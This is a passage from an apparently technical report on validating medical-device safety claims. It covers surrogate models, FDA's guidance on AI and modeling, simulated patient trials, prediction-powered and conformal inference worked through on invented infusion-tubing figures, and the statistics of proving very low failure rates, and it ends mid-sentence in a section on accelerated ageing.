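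A surrogate can be badly wrong outside its training range without any sign of it. For example, with the original tubing, the formula gives a delay of 48 seconds at 30 ml/h and 24 seconds at 60 ml/h. A straight line through those two points is a very simple surrogate, and it stays close to the formula between them. At 45 ml/h, the line gives 36 seconds and the formula gives 32. At 120 ml/h, the line gives −24 seconds, which is obviously impossible. At 15 ml/h, it gives 60 seconds, which looks plausible and would just meet the limit, but the formula gives 96 seconds.

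A neural network can fit a curve much better than a straight line can, but training does not constrain its answers where there are no data. A simulation may also be wrong there, but its results still follow from its equations, and engineers can ask whether those equations should hold under the new conditions. The software around the surrogate should therefore reject inputs outside the tested range and send them to the simulation or a bench test. It should check combinations of inputs as well as each input separately, because the training data might include low flows and low temperatures but never both together.

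### The gap in the guidance for devices

FDA's 2023 guidance covers only part of a pump maker's surrogate of this kind. It applies to physics-based, mechanistic and other first-principles models, and its abstract excludes statistical or data-driven models. The exclusion was already in the draft. According to RAPS, the society for regulatory affairs professionals, the device industry association AdvaMed commented that FDA should consider models by their context instead of their type.

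*Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, 2024) lists surrogates trained on simulations among hybrid methods, which combine physics with a learned part. At the webinar, Pathmanathan advised makers to separate the parts as far as possible, apply the guidance to the physics, and look to other FDA resources for the learned part. The guidance therefore helps assess how well the simulation matches reality, but not how well the surrogate matches the simulation. FDA's published guidance on AI-enabled devices and its August discussion paper on generative AI devices (FDA, 2026) do not cover the surrogate either, because they concern AI inside a device, whereas this surrogate only produces evidence about one.

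A maker can still submit a surrogate's results, and FDA's staff encourage makers to bring such cases to them early, but the maker has to negotiate what counts as enough evidence. AdvaMed seems to be right about the opening steps, since the question, the context of use and the risk don't depend on how a model works. The later steps do, because a trained network has no physics equations for engineers to verify, and V&V 20's three uncertainties leave out the effect of retraining it on different data.

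A drug company that uses a learned model to help choose a dose has final FDA guidance on general principles, but a company that uses one to predict when a pump's alarm will sound does not. FDA issued the drug guidance, M15, in June 2026. It borrows concepts from V&V 40, includes AI and machine learning among its methods, and encourages validation with independent data, which it says can be essential.

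### The seven-step draft

FDA has written more specific advice for AI models in drug submissions. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) asks a company to

1. define the question of interest,
2. define the model's context of use,
3. assess the model risk,
4. plan how to establish the model's credibility,
5. carry out the plan,
6. document the results and any departures from the plan, and
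7. decide whether the model is adequate for that context of use.

The key concepts in the first three steps come from V&V 40, which ASME developed for physics-based models. FDA's draft applies them to learned models, which strengthens the case for doing the same with devices. The draft illustrates these steps with two hypothetical drugs.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which trial participants are at low risk of a life-threatening reaction and can go home after a dose? | Do the filled vials contain the specified volume? |
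| What the model does | Sorts participants by risk, using their characteristics and laboratory values | Judges the fill level from images of every vial |
| Other evidence | None | Measured volumes of a sample from each batch |
| Influence | High | Low |
| Consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

Drug B's influence rating looks too low. If a machine underfills a whole batch, testing a sample will reveal it. If it underfills one vial in a thousand at random, a sample of 50 will contain no underfilled vials about 95 per cent of the time (0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95), and only the model could then detect the fault. Other evidence should lower the influence rating only for the kinds of mistake that it would detect. When the two ratings differ, M15 allows the more important one to determine the overall risk, so a company could rate the same model as high risk.

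For the fourth step, the draft lists what a plan may need to contain, with more detail expected as the risk rises. The company describes the model, the data and the training, and reports performance with confidence intervals. It explains how it kept the test data independent of the data used to build the model, for example by taking them from a different clinical trial or different batches. If people will use the model's output to make a decision, the company should test the people and the model together. It should also describe the reference method behind the test data and how well that method performs.

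The seventh step gives a company several options if the model is not credible enough, and a pump maker could apply them to the 60-second claim that failed. The maker could reduce the model's influence by clamping the line at 30 ml/h. It could test the model more rigorously, give it more training data, or change the modelling approach. It could add a control, such as software that prevents the pump from running below 39 ml/h with the softer tubing. It could also reject the model for this use or narrow the use.

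The draft also asks companies to watch for data drift, where the inputs a model receives in use come to differ from those it learned from. If a supplier changed the plastic in the tubing, the old comparisons would no longer show that a model of the pump was accurate, even though the model hadn't changed.

The draft excludes AI that a company uses for internal efficiency, such as writing a submission, as long as this does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. If a language model misquotes a dose limit in a safety document, its use may not meet that condition, and the company will not know until someone traces the number to its source.

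The framework was still a draft in mid-2026. FDA's page for it is labeled "Draft" and "Not for implementation", FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* describes it as a draft, and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* lists it as pending. Even the final version would contain recommendations, not legal requirements.

It is unclear when a final version will come. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the commissioner who championed AI at the agency has stepped down and that its chief AI officer has left. The acting commissioner says AI remains a priority. Tala Fakhouri, the draft's named contact in FDA's drug centre, told Bilodeau it was now unclear who was leading the agency's AI efforts.

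### Trials on simulated patients

Engineers can run an in silico trial, or virtual patient trial, by connecting a model of a device to models of many different patients. The simulated patients are meant to vary as real ones do. In its webinar, FDA calls the method emerging.

The best-known success concerns insulin pumps. In 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal trials of the algorithms that decide how much insulin a pump delivers. The simulator had 300 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, with 100 each of adults, adolescents and children. Its model of how the body handles a meal came from tracer measurements on 204 people without diabetes, which the researchers adapted to represent the disease. In 2014 researchers reported that a later version matched 96 post-meal glucose traces from 24 real patients.

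The simulator replaced animal testing but not the human trials that followed. This made the substitution easier to defend, because animals are also only models of people with diabetes, and a bad algorithm that passed the simulator would still be tested in a supervised trial before it reached the market.

In 2018, FDA scientists published VICTRE, a simulated trial that tested whether tomosynthesis, which builds a breast image from X-rays taken at several angles, finds lesions better than ordinary digital mammography. The scientists generated 2,986 virtual patients, and software read the images. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that a reader ranks an image with a lesion above one without. They then compared the gain in AUC from tomosynthesis with the gain in an earlier trial with real women and radiologists. Standard errors are in brackets.

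| Type of lesion | Gain in AUC, simulated trial | Gain in AUC, human trial |
|---|---|---|
| Masses | 0.090 (0.008) | 0.065 (0.017) |
| Calcifications | 0.027 (0.004) | −0.047 (0.032) |

Both trials found that tomosynthesis helped more with masses than with calcifications, and the scientists considered the results consistent. The results do agree for masses, but for calcifications the simulated trial favoured tomosynthesis and the human trial leaned against it. The two calcification results differ by 0.074, about 2.3 times the standard error of the difference, which would be unlikely by chance alone. A regulator who had only the simulation would have seen a small, precise benefit for calcifications that the human trial did not find.

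The standard error of 0.004 measures only how much the result would change with another set of virtual patients from the same program. Adding more virtual patients can make it arbitrarily small, but does not correct an error in the program.

Justifying a virtual population is harder than justifying a single prediction, because a virtual patient usually has no real counterpart to measure. The 2023 guidance therefore allows makers to compare the virtual and real populations as a whole. RegDesk says the comparisons can include means, variances and full distributions, as well as the patients' demographics, anatomy and illnesses. Populations can match on all of these while the model is wrong about individuals. For example, if half of the real patients respond strongly to a drug and half weakly, a model could predict the right number of each but assign the strong response to the wrong half. The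 distributions of responses would be identical, but a pump that set its dose by the model would overdose the strong responders and underdose the weak ones.

At the webinar, someone asked whether computer models alone could support approval of a device in the highest risk class when a clinical trial was impractical. Finn Donaldson, who leads a team of FDA device reviewers, said this was possible in theory but would be quite challenging in practice, because the model would have the maximum influence on the decision and a mistake would have nearly the most serious consequences. He thought a mixture of real clinical data and simulated data was more attainable, and mentioned a mock submission that combined the two using Bayesian statistics.

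The main objection to going further is that a virtual trial can reveal only the harms that somebody thought to model. If the simulated needle cannot slip out of the vein, for example, the trial will record no infiltrations, even with a million virtual patients. A trial on people can reveal problems that nobody predicted, such as an allergy to the adhesive that holds the needle in place or a nurse silencing the wrong alarm.

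## Using a few measurements to correct many predictions

Sometimes a maker needs one number about a whole population, such as the share of a batch that is defective. It may be able to predict the result for every unit easily but measure only a few, because the test destroys the unit, the diagnosis requires a biopsy, or the reading takes an expert's time.

Suppose the infusion pump's maker receives 20,000 sets of the softer tubing. A set is defective if it stretches further than the specification allows, which delays the alarm. The only sure test is to stretch the set on a rig, and nobody can sell it afterwards. A neural network predicts from a photograph whether each set is defective, and it flags 800 of them, or 4 per cent. (All the tubing figures are invented.)

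The maker could treat the predictions as measurements, but *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025) warns that this can give biased estimates, understated uncertainty and even associations that point the wrong way. The maker could also ignore the network and rely on a random sample of stretched sets, which is sound but uses more tubing. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches by averaging the predictions over all the units, then adding the average error (measured minus predicted) found in a small measured sample.

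### The corrected estimate

Technicians stretch 400 sets, chosen at random.

| | Defective | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the network | 14 | 2 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 376 |

The network missed 8 defects and raised 2 false alarms. Let f be 1 for a flagged set and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 for a set that is really defective. With N predictions and n measurements,

estimate = (mean of f over the N sets) + (mean of Y − f over the n measured sets)

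= 0.04 + (8 − 2)/400 = 0.055.

The corrected defect rate is 5.5 per cent. Its variance has one part from the predictions and one from the measured errors:

variance = var(f)/N + var(Y − f)/n

= 0.0384/20,000 + 0.0248/400 ≈ 0.000064.

The square root of this variance is the standard error, 0.8 percentage points. Almost all of the variance comes from the second part, so photographing another million sets would hardly reduce it. The 400 measurements alone also give an estimate of 5.5 per cent (22/400), but the variance of that estimate is var(Y)/n = 0.0520/400, so its standard error is 1.1 percentage points.

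| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone | 4.0% | 0.14 points | 3.7 to 4.3% |
| Measurements alone | 5.5% | 1.1 points | 3.3 to 7.7% |
| Predictions with correction | 5.5% | 0.8 points | 3.9 to 7.1% |

The predictions alone give the narrowest interval, but it is probably in the wrong place. The corrected interval would support a claim that at most 7.5 per cent of the sets are defective, but the measurements alone would not. The technicians would have to destroy about 810 sets instead of 400 to reach 0.8 points without the network.

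The two estimates agree here only because the sample contained the same share of flagged sets as the whole batch. Suppose the sample had instead contained 24 flagged sets, 21 of them defective, along with the 8 missed defects. The measurements alone would give 29/400, or 7.25 per cent. The correction would be (8 − 3)/400, or 1.25 percentage points, and adding it to the 4 per cent flagged in the whole batch would give 5.25 per cent. This estimate is lower because it accounts for the excess of flagged sets in the sample.

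Survey statisticians have long used this calculation, which they call the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge this, and extend the idea to medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients without assuming anything about how the model works. The simple interval, however, assumes that the sample contains enough errors to estimate their variance. If the 400 sets had contained no errors, the formula would give a standard error of 0.14 points, which is far too small. A claim about very rare failures therefore needs a different kind of bound.

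### When the predictions are poor

If the network flagged 4 per cent of the sets at random, its errors would vary more than the defects themselves. The variance of Y − f would be 0.0520 + 0.0384 = 0.0904, and the standard error would rise to 1.5 points. The maker would get a more precise estimate from the measurements alone.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, guard against this with a weight, λ, on the predictions:

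estimate = (mean of Y, measured sets) + λ × (mean of f, all sets − mean of f, measured sets).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the predictions. The best value for a mean is

λ = cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) × var(f)],

which the maker estimates from the data. For random flags the covariance is zero, so λ comes out close to 0 and the measurements stand alone. For the tubing network λ is 0.84, and the standard error falls slightly, from 0.80 to 0.78 points. Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2025), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, go further and first learn how the predictions deviate from the measurements, which helps when a model is wrong in a systematic way.

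In *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the rule of thumb for planning is that the share of measurements saved is roughly R², the square of the correlation between prediction and measurement. For the tubing, R² is 0.54, so the network's predictions save about half the measurements. A correlation of 0.5 saves only a quarter, and 0.3 saves 9 per cent. The planning formulas become unreliable with fewer than 20 measured units, and many destructive test programmes are that small.

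None of this protects a maker who trained the network on the same sets that supply the correction, because the network will look more accurate than it is, just as a surrogate does when test data leaks into its training. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) call this double-dipping in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, and found that on housing price data it produced intervals that were too narrow and missed the true value too often. If the maker has no other data to train on, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes how to compare each unit's measurement with the prediction of a model trained on the other units.

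The measured sets must also represent the batch. If the weakest sets burst on the rig before the technician gets a reading and are missing from the log, the average error describes only the stronger sets. Song and colleagues show that when the chance of a measurement being missing depends on its value, every method they tried is biased, including the plain average of the measurements.

### Choosing which units to measure

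Technicians who can run 400 tests will want to run them on flagged sets. If the sample is typical, 700 of the 800 flagged sets in the whole batch are defective, and so are 400 of the 19,200 sets that the network passed. Suppose the technicians stretch only 400 flagged sets. They find 350 defects and 50 false alarms, conclude that seven-eighths of the flags are right, and report a defect rate of 3.5 per cent. The true rate is 5.5 per cent. Their tests could reveal false alarms but not missed defects, so the correction could only lower the network's estimate.

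Unequal sampling is still possible if every set has a known chance of selection above zero. Each measured error then counts in inverse proportion to that chance, π:

correction = (1/N) × sum of (Y − f)/π over the measured sets.

A set with a 1 in 75 chance of selection is weighted to represent 75 sets. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) use this weighting to direct measurements to the units on which the model is least certain. According to *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026), the best selection rule for estimating a mean makes the selection probability, π, proportional to the square root of the expected squared error.

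Suppose the network gives a borderline score to 2,000 sets and is wrong on 20 per cent of them, but is wrong on only 0.56 per cent of the other 18,000. The rule then makes a borderline set six times as likely as any other to be tested on the rig. With 400 tests, each borderline set has an 8 per cent chance of being tested, and each of the others has a chance of about 1.3 per cent.

| | Sets measured | Missed defects | False alarms | Each counts as |
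|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 160 | 28 | 4 | 12.5 sets |
| Other | 240 | 1 | 1 | 75 sets |

The weighted correction is (350 − 50 + 75 − 75)/20,000, or 1.5 points, which again gives a defect rate of 5.5 per cent. Without the weights it would be (29 − 5)/400, or 6 points, and the maker would report 10 per cent. The standard error of the weighted estimate is about 0.6 points, compared with 0.8 for 400 sets chosen at random.

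This gain depends on the network's uncertainty being high where its predictions are likely to be wrong. If it makes a wrong prediction with high confidence for a set with a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, and that set is tested on the rig, the single error moves the estimate by 5 points. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) finds that such extreme probabilities can inflate the variance, and proposes a more cautious sampling rule. The weights also require a computer to draw the sets at random, because when a technician picks out sets that look odd, there is no known selection probability π to divide by.

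### Savings on roads, robots and patients

The largest saving among recent engineering studies comes from self-driving cars. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimated the average closest distance between a test car and another vehicle at intersections, using 138 real events, a simulated replay of each, and 781 further simulated events. With a tuned correction much like the one above, they cut the variance of the estimate by 82.9 per cent. They would have needed 807 real events to get the same precision without simulation.

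The simulator reconstructed scenes from logged drives, and its results correlated at 0.995 with the real ones, a level few makers can expect. Extreme cases also matter more for safety than the average, since a car can keep a comfortable distance on average and still hit something. Luo and colleagues say that measuring such cases is critical but outside their method. They also assume that the real events are a random sample, whereas engineers often collect the interesting ones.

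For a four-legged robot, the same team had 200 real tests and 400 extra simulations, but the correlation was only 0.07 and the variance fell by 0.3 per cent. They then used 50 of the real tests to train a function that predicted real performance from the simulated result and the commanded speed, which raised the correlation to 0.62. By their formula, 145 real tests combined with simulation would give an estimate as precise as 200 real tests alone, and they report that matching the improvement without simulation would take 38 per cent more tests. But the 50 tests used for training bring the total to 195, so the saving is nearer to five tests.

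In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) estimated how well a robot arm picks up and places objects, mostly toy kitchen items.

| Control program and test | Correlation with simulation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one task, 60 paired objects, up to 700 extra simulations | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose, 60 paired trials, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
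| General-purpose, 60 paired trials, hardest position left out | −0.05 | None |

The last two rows concern the same robot, program and simulator. The simulator apparently predicted little except that one position was hard, so its predictions didn't help once that position was removed. A maker therefore can't assume that a correlation found under one set of test conditions will hold under another.

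Badithela and colleagues chose intervals that hold for small samples, though these are wider. They also tested the kind of correction used in the driving study on a problem where they could work out the right answer. As they added simulations, its intervals contained that answer less often. A safety case should therefore use the wider intervals. One weakness of the robot study is that the extra simulated objects came from a different collection from the real ones, although they were chosen to be similar. If the simulated objects were easier to grasp, the average prediction would be too high, and the paired trials would not reveal the error.

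In medicine, the most established relative of this method is prognostic covariate adjustment (PROCOVA), from the company Unlearn.AI. A model trained on earlier patients predicts how each participant in a randomised trial would fare without the new treatment, and the analysis adjusts for that prediction. Every participant's outcome is still measured, and the model serves only to reduce the variation between patients. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) points out that randomisation keeps the comparison fair even if the predictions are useless.

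The adjustment modestly reduces the number of patients a trial needs. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (2026) cites a retrospective analysis of the AWARE trial in Alzheimer's disease, in which the adjustment lowered the unexplained variance by about 9 to 15 per cent. With the same reduction, a new trial that would otherwise need 600 patients could enrol about 510 to 546. The European Medicines Agency has issued a qualification opinion supporting PROCOVA, and *Regulatory Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence Models to Reduce Sample Sizes* (2026) notes that the FDA recommends adjusting for variables expected to predict the outcome. Regulators have found this use easier to accept, presumably because a bad model reduces the trial's precision but does not create a false benefit.

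Prediction-powered inference in the strict sense leaves some outcomes unmeasured. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) applies it to the prevalence of diabetes, using health survey answers for everyone and confirmed diagnoses for only some people. A prevalence figure is useful to a health service planning its budget, but it doesn't show whether a particular person has diabetes.

### A range for each prediction

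A batch's defect rate does not show whether the one pump a nurse depends on is sound. Conformal prediction turns a single prediction into a range that contains the true value with a stated probability. It requires measurements of units that were not used to train the model, but no assumptions about how the model works.

Suppose a surrogate model predicts the alarm delay of individual pumps, and technicians measure the delay on 99 of them. They calculate the size of the model's error for each pump and sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest. For a 90 per cent range they take the error in position

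(99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90.

If that error is 7 seconds, every new prediction gets a margin of 7 seconds either way, so a predicted delay of 50 seconds becomes a range of 43 to 57 seconds.

If the new pump comes from the same production as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so the chance that it is among the 90 smallest is 90 per cent. This guarantee is the same for a poor model as for a good one, but the poor model's ranges are wider. To guarantee 99 per cent, the technicians need at least 99 measured pumps, and with exactly 99 they have to use the largest error they measured to set the range.

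This 90 per cent is an average over all the pumps or patients that the method might meet. Suppose 80 per cent of patients are adults, whose ranges are right 97 per cent of the time, and the rest are children, whose ranges are right 62 per cent of the time. The average is

0.80 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.62 = 0.90,

so the guarantee holds while more than a third of the children get a wrong range. The maker can fix this particular problem by calibrating separately on children, if it has enough measurements of them. The same problem can then recur among premature babies, or among children on one drug. Without further assumptions, no method can promise 90 per cent for every possible patient and still give ranges narrow enough to be useful.

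A safety case should therefore state which group the average covers, and should not apply the 90 per cent to pumps selected because of their predictions. The model may be especially inaccurate for pumps with a predicted delay of 52 seconds, whose ranges end just inside the 60-second limit.

A change in conditions breaks the counting argument, because the new pump no longer has an equal chance of each place in the order. Suppose a new tubing supplier adds 12 seconds to every delay and the model's inputs do not reflect the change. A range of 7 seconds either way then contains the true delay only for pumps whose delay the model used to overestimate by at least 5 seconds. Coverage could fall from 90 per cent to almost nothing, and the ranges would look the same as before. Reweighting the measured errors can restore the guarantee if only the mix of known conditions has changed, for example to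 more children and fewer adults, but not if the new tubing has never been measured. The same limit applies to the corrected defect rate, so the maker has to take a fresh random sample after any such change.

### When the reference measurement is wrong

Both methods treat the measurement as the truth. If a timer has random errors that average out to zero, they widen the interval for an average delay but do not shift it. A test that sorts units into defective and sound is less forgiving. Let p be the true defect rate, s the share of defective sets that fail the test, and q the share of sound sets that wrongly fail it. Then

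rate found = s × p + q × (1 − p),

and so p = (rate found − q) / (s − q).

If the stretching rig catches 90 per cent of defective sets and wrongly fails 1 per cent of sound ones, the corrected rate of 5.5 per cent corresponds to a true rate of 5.1 per cent. If it wrongly fails 3 per cent of sound sets, the true rate is only 2.9 per cent, and more than half of the sets that failed were fine. Even a small q has a large effect because sound sets far outnumber defective ones. Stretching more sets on the same rig would narrow the interval around 5.5 per cent without moving it. To estimate s and q, the maker needs sets whose condition it knows from a better instrument, and the final interval should include the uncertainty in both.

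Many expert readings cannot be checked against a measurement, so researchers use a panel of experts instead. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), which analyses data on 227 radiologists, uses the judgements of five experts as its reference. It also tests the results against a reference built from other radiologists' assessments. One of the references supplied with the data could change depending on whether the radiologists had AI assistance. The analysis therefore leaves the radiologist under study out of the reference and keeps the reference for each case the same for that person's readings with and without AI.

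A pump maker could create the same problem by showing technicians the network's prediction before they read the rig. If they resolve doubtful readings to match it, the average error and the standard error both shrink, and the corrected estimate moves towards the uncorrected one. Hiding the prediction until the reading is in the log prevents this, but it does not help if the network was trained on readings from the same faulty rig. If that rig reads low for thick-walled tubing, the network and the technicians will pass the same bad sets, and only a different instrument will show that they are bad.

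## Failure rates too small to measure before deployment

If all 400 tubing sets had passed on the stretching rig, the maker could have set an upper limit on the defect rate but could not have claimed that it was zero. If each set has a probability p of being defective, the chance that n randomly chosen sets all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 400 sets, this chance falls to 5 per cent when p is 0.75 per cent. A batch with a higher defect rate would very probably have produced at least one failure.

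To plan a test, engineers choose the confidence level C and the rate p that they want to rule out, and solve for the number of tests:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is at most p takes ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) tests without a failure. For small p, this is roughly 3/p, because ln(0.05) is about −3.0 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. If a pump's maker wants to claim that its alarm misses at most one blocked line in 1,000, technicians need 2,995 tests without a miss. At a minute per test, this takes about 50 hours. If the alarm misses once, they need about 4,700 tests in all.

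| Claim, at 95 per cent confidence | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| 1 failure in 1,000 demands | 2,995 demands |
| 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 29,956 demands |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (US drivers, 2013) | 275 million miles |
| 1 failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

The formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the technicians ran their tests in batches of 100 on the same tubing at the same temperature, and each batch always passed or failed as a whole, the 3,000 tests would amount to only 30, and the bound would rise from 0.1 per cent to 9.5 per cent. Real tests are rarely that closely linked, but Salako and Muhammad (2025) report in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that earlier work has shown that even small departures from independence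 can matter a great deal.

The billion-hour target comes from civil aviation, where it applies to catastrophic failures. It is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this target would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

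### The arguments of 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. At that limit, testers would have to run one unit for an average of 1.14 million years, or 10,000 units for 114 years, to see one failure. Butler and Finelli then examined two ways to avoid such a long test.

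One approach was to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program still failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first bug was fixed, but on only 0.08 per cent after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes. But each bug causes failures more rarely than the one before, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

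Another approach was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails once in a million runs and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. However, programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independence would predict. To show that three particular versions do not share failures, testers would have to look for an event as rare as the one the voting is supposed to prevent. If shared failures happen once in ten million hours, 100 years of testing would probably reveal none.

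Littlewood and Strigini asked what a period of perfect operation tells an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. They used Bayesian inference, which gives the unknown rate a range of probabilities before the test (the prior) and updates them with the results. After t₀ hours without a failure,

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours has a 50 per cent chance of running perfectly for another 1,000, and a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting a million. Anyone who claims higher odds must be relying mostly on what they believed before the test.

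Littlewood and Strigini did not conclude that such systems are unsafe. The record of modern aircraft, which Bloomfield and Rushby cite in favour of the industry's verification methods, suggests that many are very safe. But that record comes from decades of flights, so regulators did not have it when they approved the first of these systems. Standards have not resolved the difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, while another part of the standard states that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

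In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini maintain their basic argument but reject a common reading of it. Other writers had credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, when they had meant only that each kind of evidence has some limit, which technology can shift. Computers can now put software through far more simulated demands than in 1993. The main doubts are then whether the simulated demands are realistic and whether the program that marks each response as right or wrong is correct.

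### Cars and larger fleets

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night, about 12.5 years. Estimating their death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

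In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on an engineering mailing list, Jones (2025) calls the 400-year figure "just silly" because it assumes only 100 cars. He calculates that 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, but 100,000 cars in daily use would already be on sale, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that makers could not establish the death rate before selling the cars.

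Real fleets have since covered much of the distance. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, reported 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel up to September 2025. This is ample for comparing injury rates, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. By the same formula, a fleet needs only about 4 million injury-free miles to show that it matches human drivers.

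Deaths are harder to assess, even with enough miles. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone. The fleet's record is no longer free of deaths if it includes every death in a crash involving a Waymo. If it includes only deaths that Waymo's software caused, the human figure of 1.09 is the wrong comparison, because it includes deaths regardless of fault. That figure also covers every kind of American road, whereas Waymo has driven mostly in a few cities. Finally, the software changes as the miles accumulate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that each version needs some road testing of its own, because a general trend of improvement does not show that the latest version is better.

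### Starting from a belief that engineers can defend

Testing alone cannot support claims of such low failure rates, so the rest of the confidence has to come from what engineers knew before testing, such as how they designed and verified the software. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires them to express this knowledge as a prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify a prior in such detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, they specify only the part of the prior they can defend, then take the worst result across all priors consistent with that part.

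In the simplest case, the engineers believe that the probability of failure on demand is at most y, with a doubt of x that they are wrong. The worst case consistent with this is that the probability is exactly y if they are right and 1 if they are wrong. The chance that the next demand fails is then

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

If the pump's engineers are 99 per cent sure that the alarm misses at most one blocked line in 10,000, then x is 0.01, y is 0.0001 and the result is 0.0101, so the maker can claim only about one miss in 100. Almost all of this comes from the engineers' 1 per cent doubt. If they were 99 per cent sure of at most one miss in a billion, the result would still be about one in 100.

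The worst case seems absurd, because an alarm that never works would fail its first test. That is why even a short failure-free test helps so much. After n successes, the assessor looks for the failure probability q that does the most damage while still having a fair chance of surviving the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, give the formula, which in this notation is

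worst case = [(1 − x) × y(1 − y)ⁿ + x × q(1 − q)ⁿ] / [(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ + x(1 − q)ⁿ],

with q chosen to make the result as large as possible. For the pump's alarm this gives:

| Failure-free tests | Worst-case chance that the next demand fails |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0101 |
| 10 | 0.00045 |
| 100 | 0.00014 |
| 1,000 | 0.000104 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001004 |

Passing ten tests reduces the worst-case failure rate more than twentyfold because it makes a highly unreliable alarm very unlikely. Further passes bring the rate close to 0.0001 but never below it, because the engineers gave no reason to believe in a lower rate. Without a prior belief, they would need nearly 30,000 failure-free tests to claim 0.0001 at 95 per cent confidence. The reduction in testing therefore depends on the engineers' 99 per cent prior confidence, and a reviewer should spend more time on where that figure came from than on the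 tests.

Zhao and colleagues reworked the RAND calculation in this way. Let g be the developers' goal, one hundredth of the human death rate p, and suppose they are 90 per cent sure of having reached it. In the worst case, the cars either just meet the goal or are only slightly worse than human drivers. The developers start with odds of 9 to 1 and need 19 to 1 for 95 per cent confidence. Since n miles without a death multiply the odds by about e^((p − g)n),

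n = ln(19/9) / (p − g) ≈ 69 million miles.

If they are only 10 per cent sure of the goal, the starting odds are 1 to 9 and the distance rises to 476 million miles, well above RAND's 275 million. To use the lower figure, they must be able to defend 90 per cent confidence that an untested car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple backup system, which engineers can verify by conventional methods, might justify that confidence, but it is hard to see what would justify it for the car's learned driving software alone.

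Salako and Muhammad show that an apparently neutral prior can contain assumptions that greatly affect how much testing is required. An assessor who treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely needs 4,602 failure-free demands to be 99 per cent sure that the next 46 will succeed. Suppose the assessor instead keeps only how much weight that prior gives to failure probabilities below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. In the worst case consistent with those three weights, the assessor needs 46,861 demands, and the tenfold difference comes entirely from details of the prior for which nobody had evidence.

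A failure during the test can also weaken the safety case more than the failure count suggests. If the only prior belief is that the software is probably free of faults, a single failure refutes it, and the worst case becomes software that almost always fails. For the case to remain valid after a failure, the assessor must also have reason to believe that any remaining faults rarely cause failures in use. Salako and Muhammad still describe ultra-high targets as "often infeasible" to demonstrate.

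### Ageing a device in an oven

When failures take years to appear, makers try to bring them forward. Heat speeds up the chemical reactions that make plastics brittle, and a common rule for medical devices is that each extra 10 °C doubles the speed:

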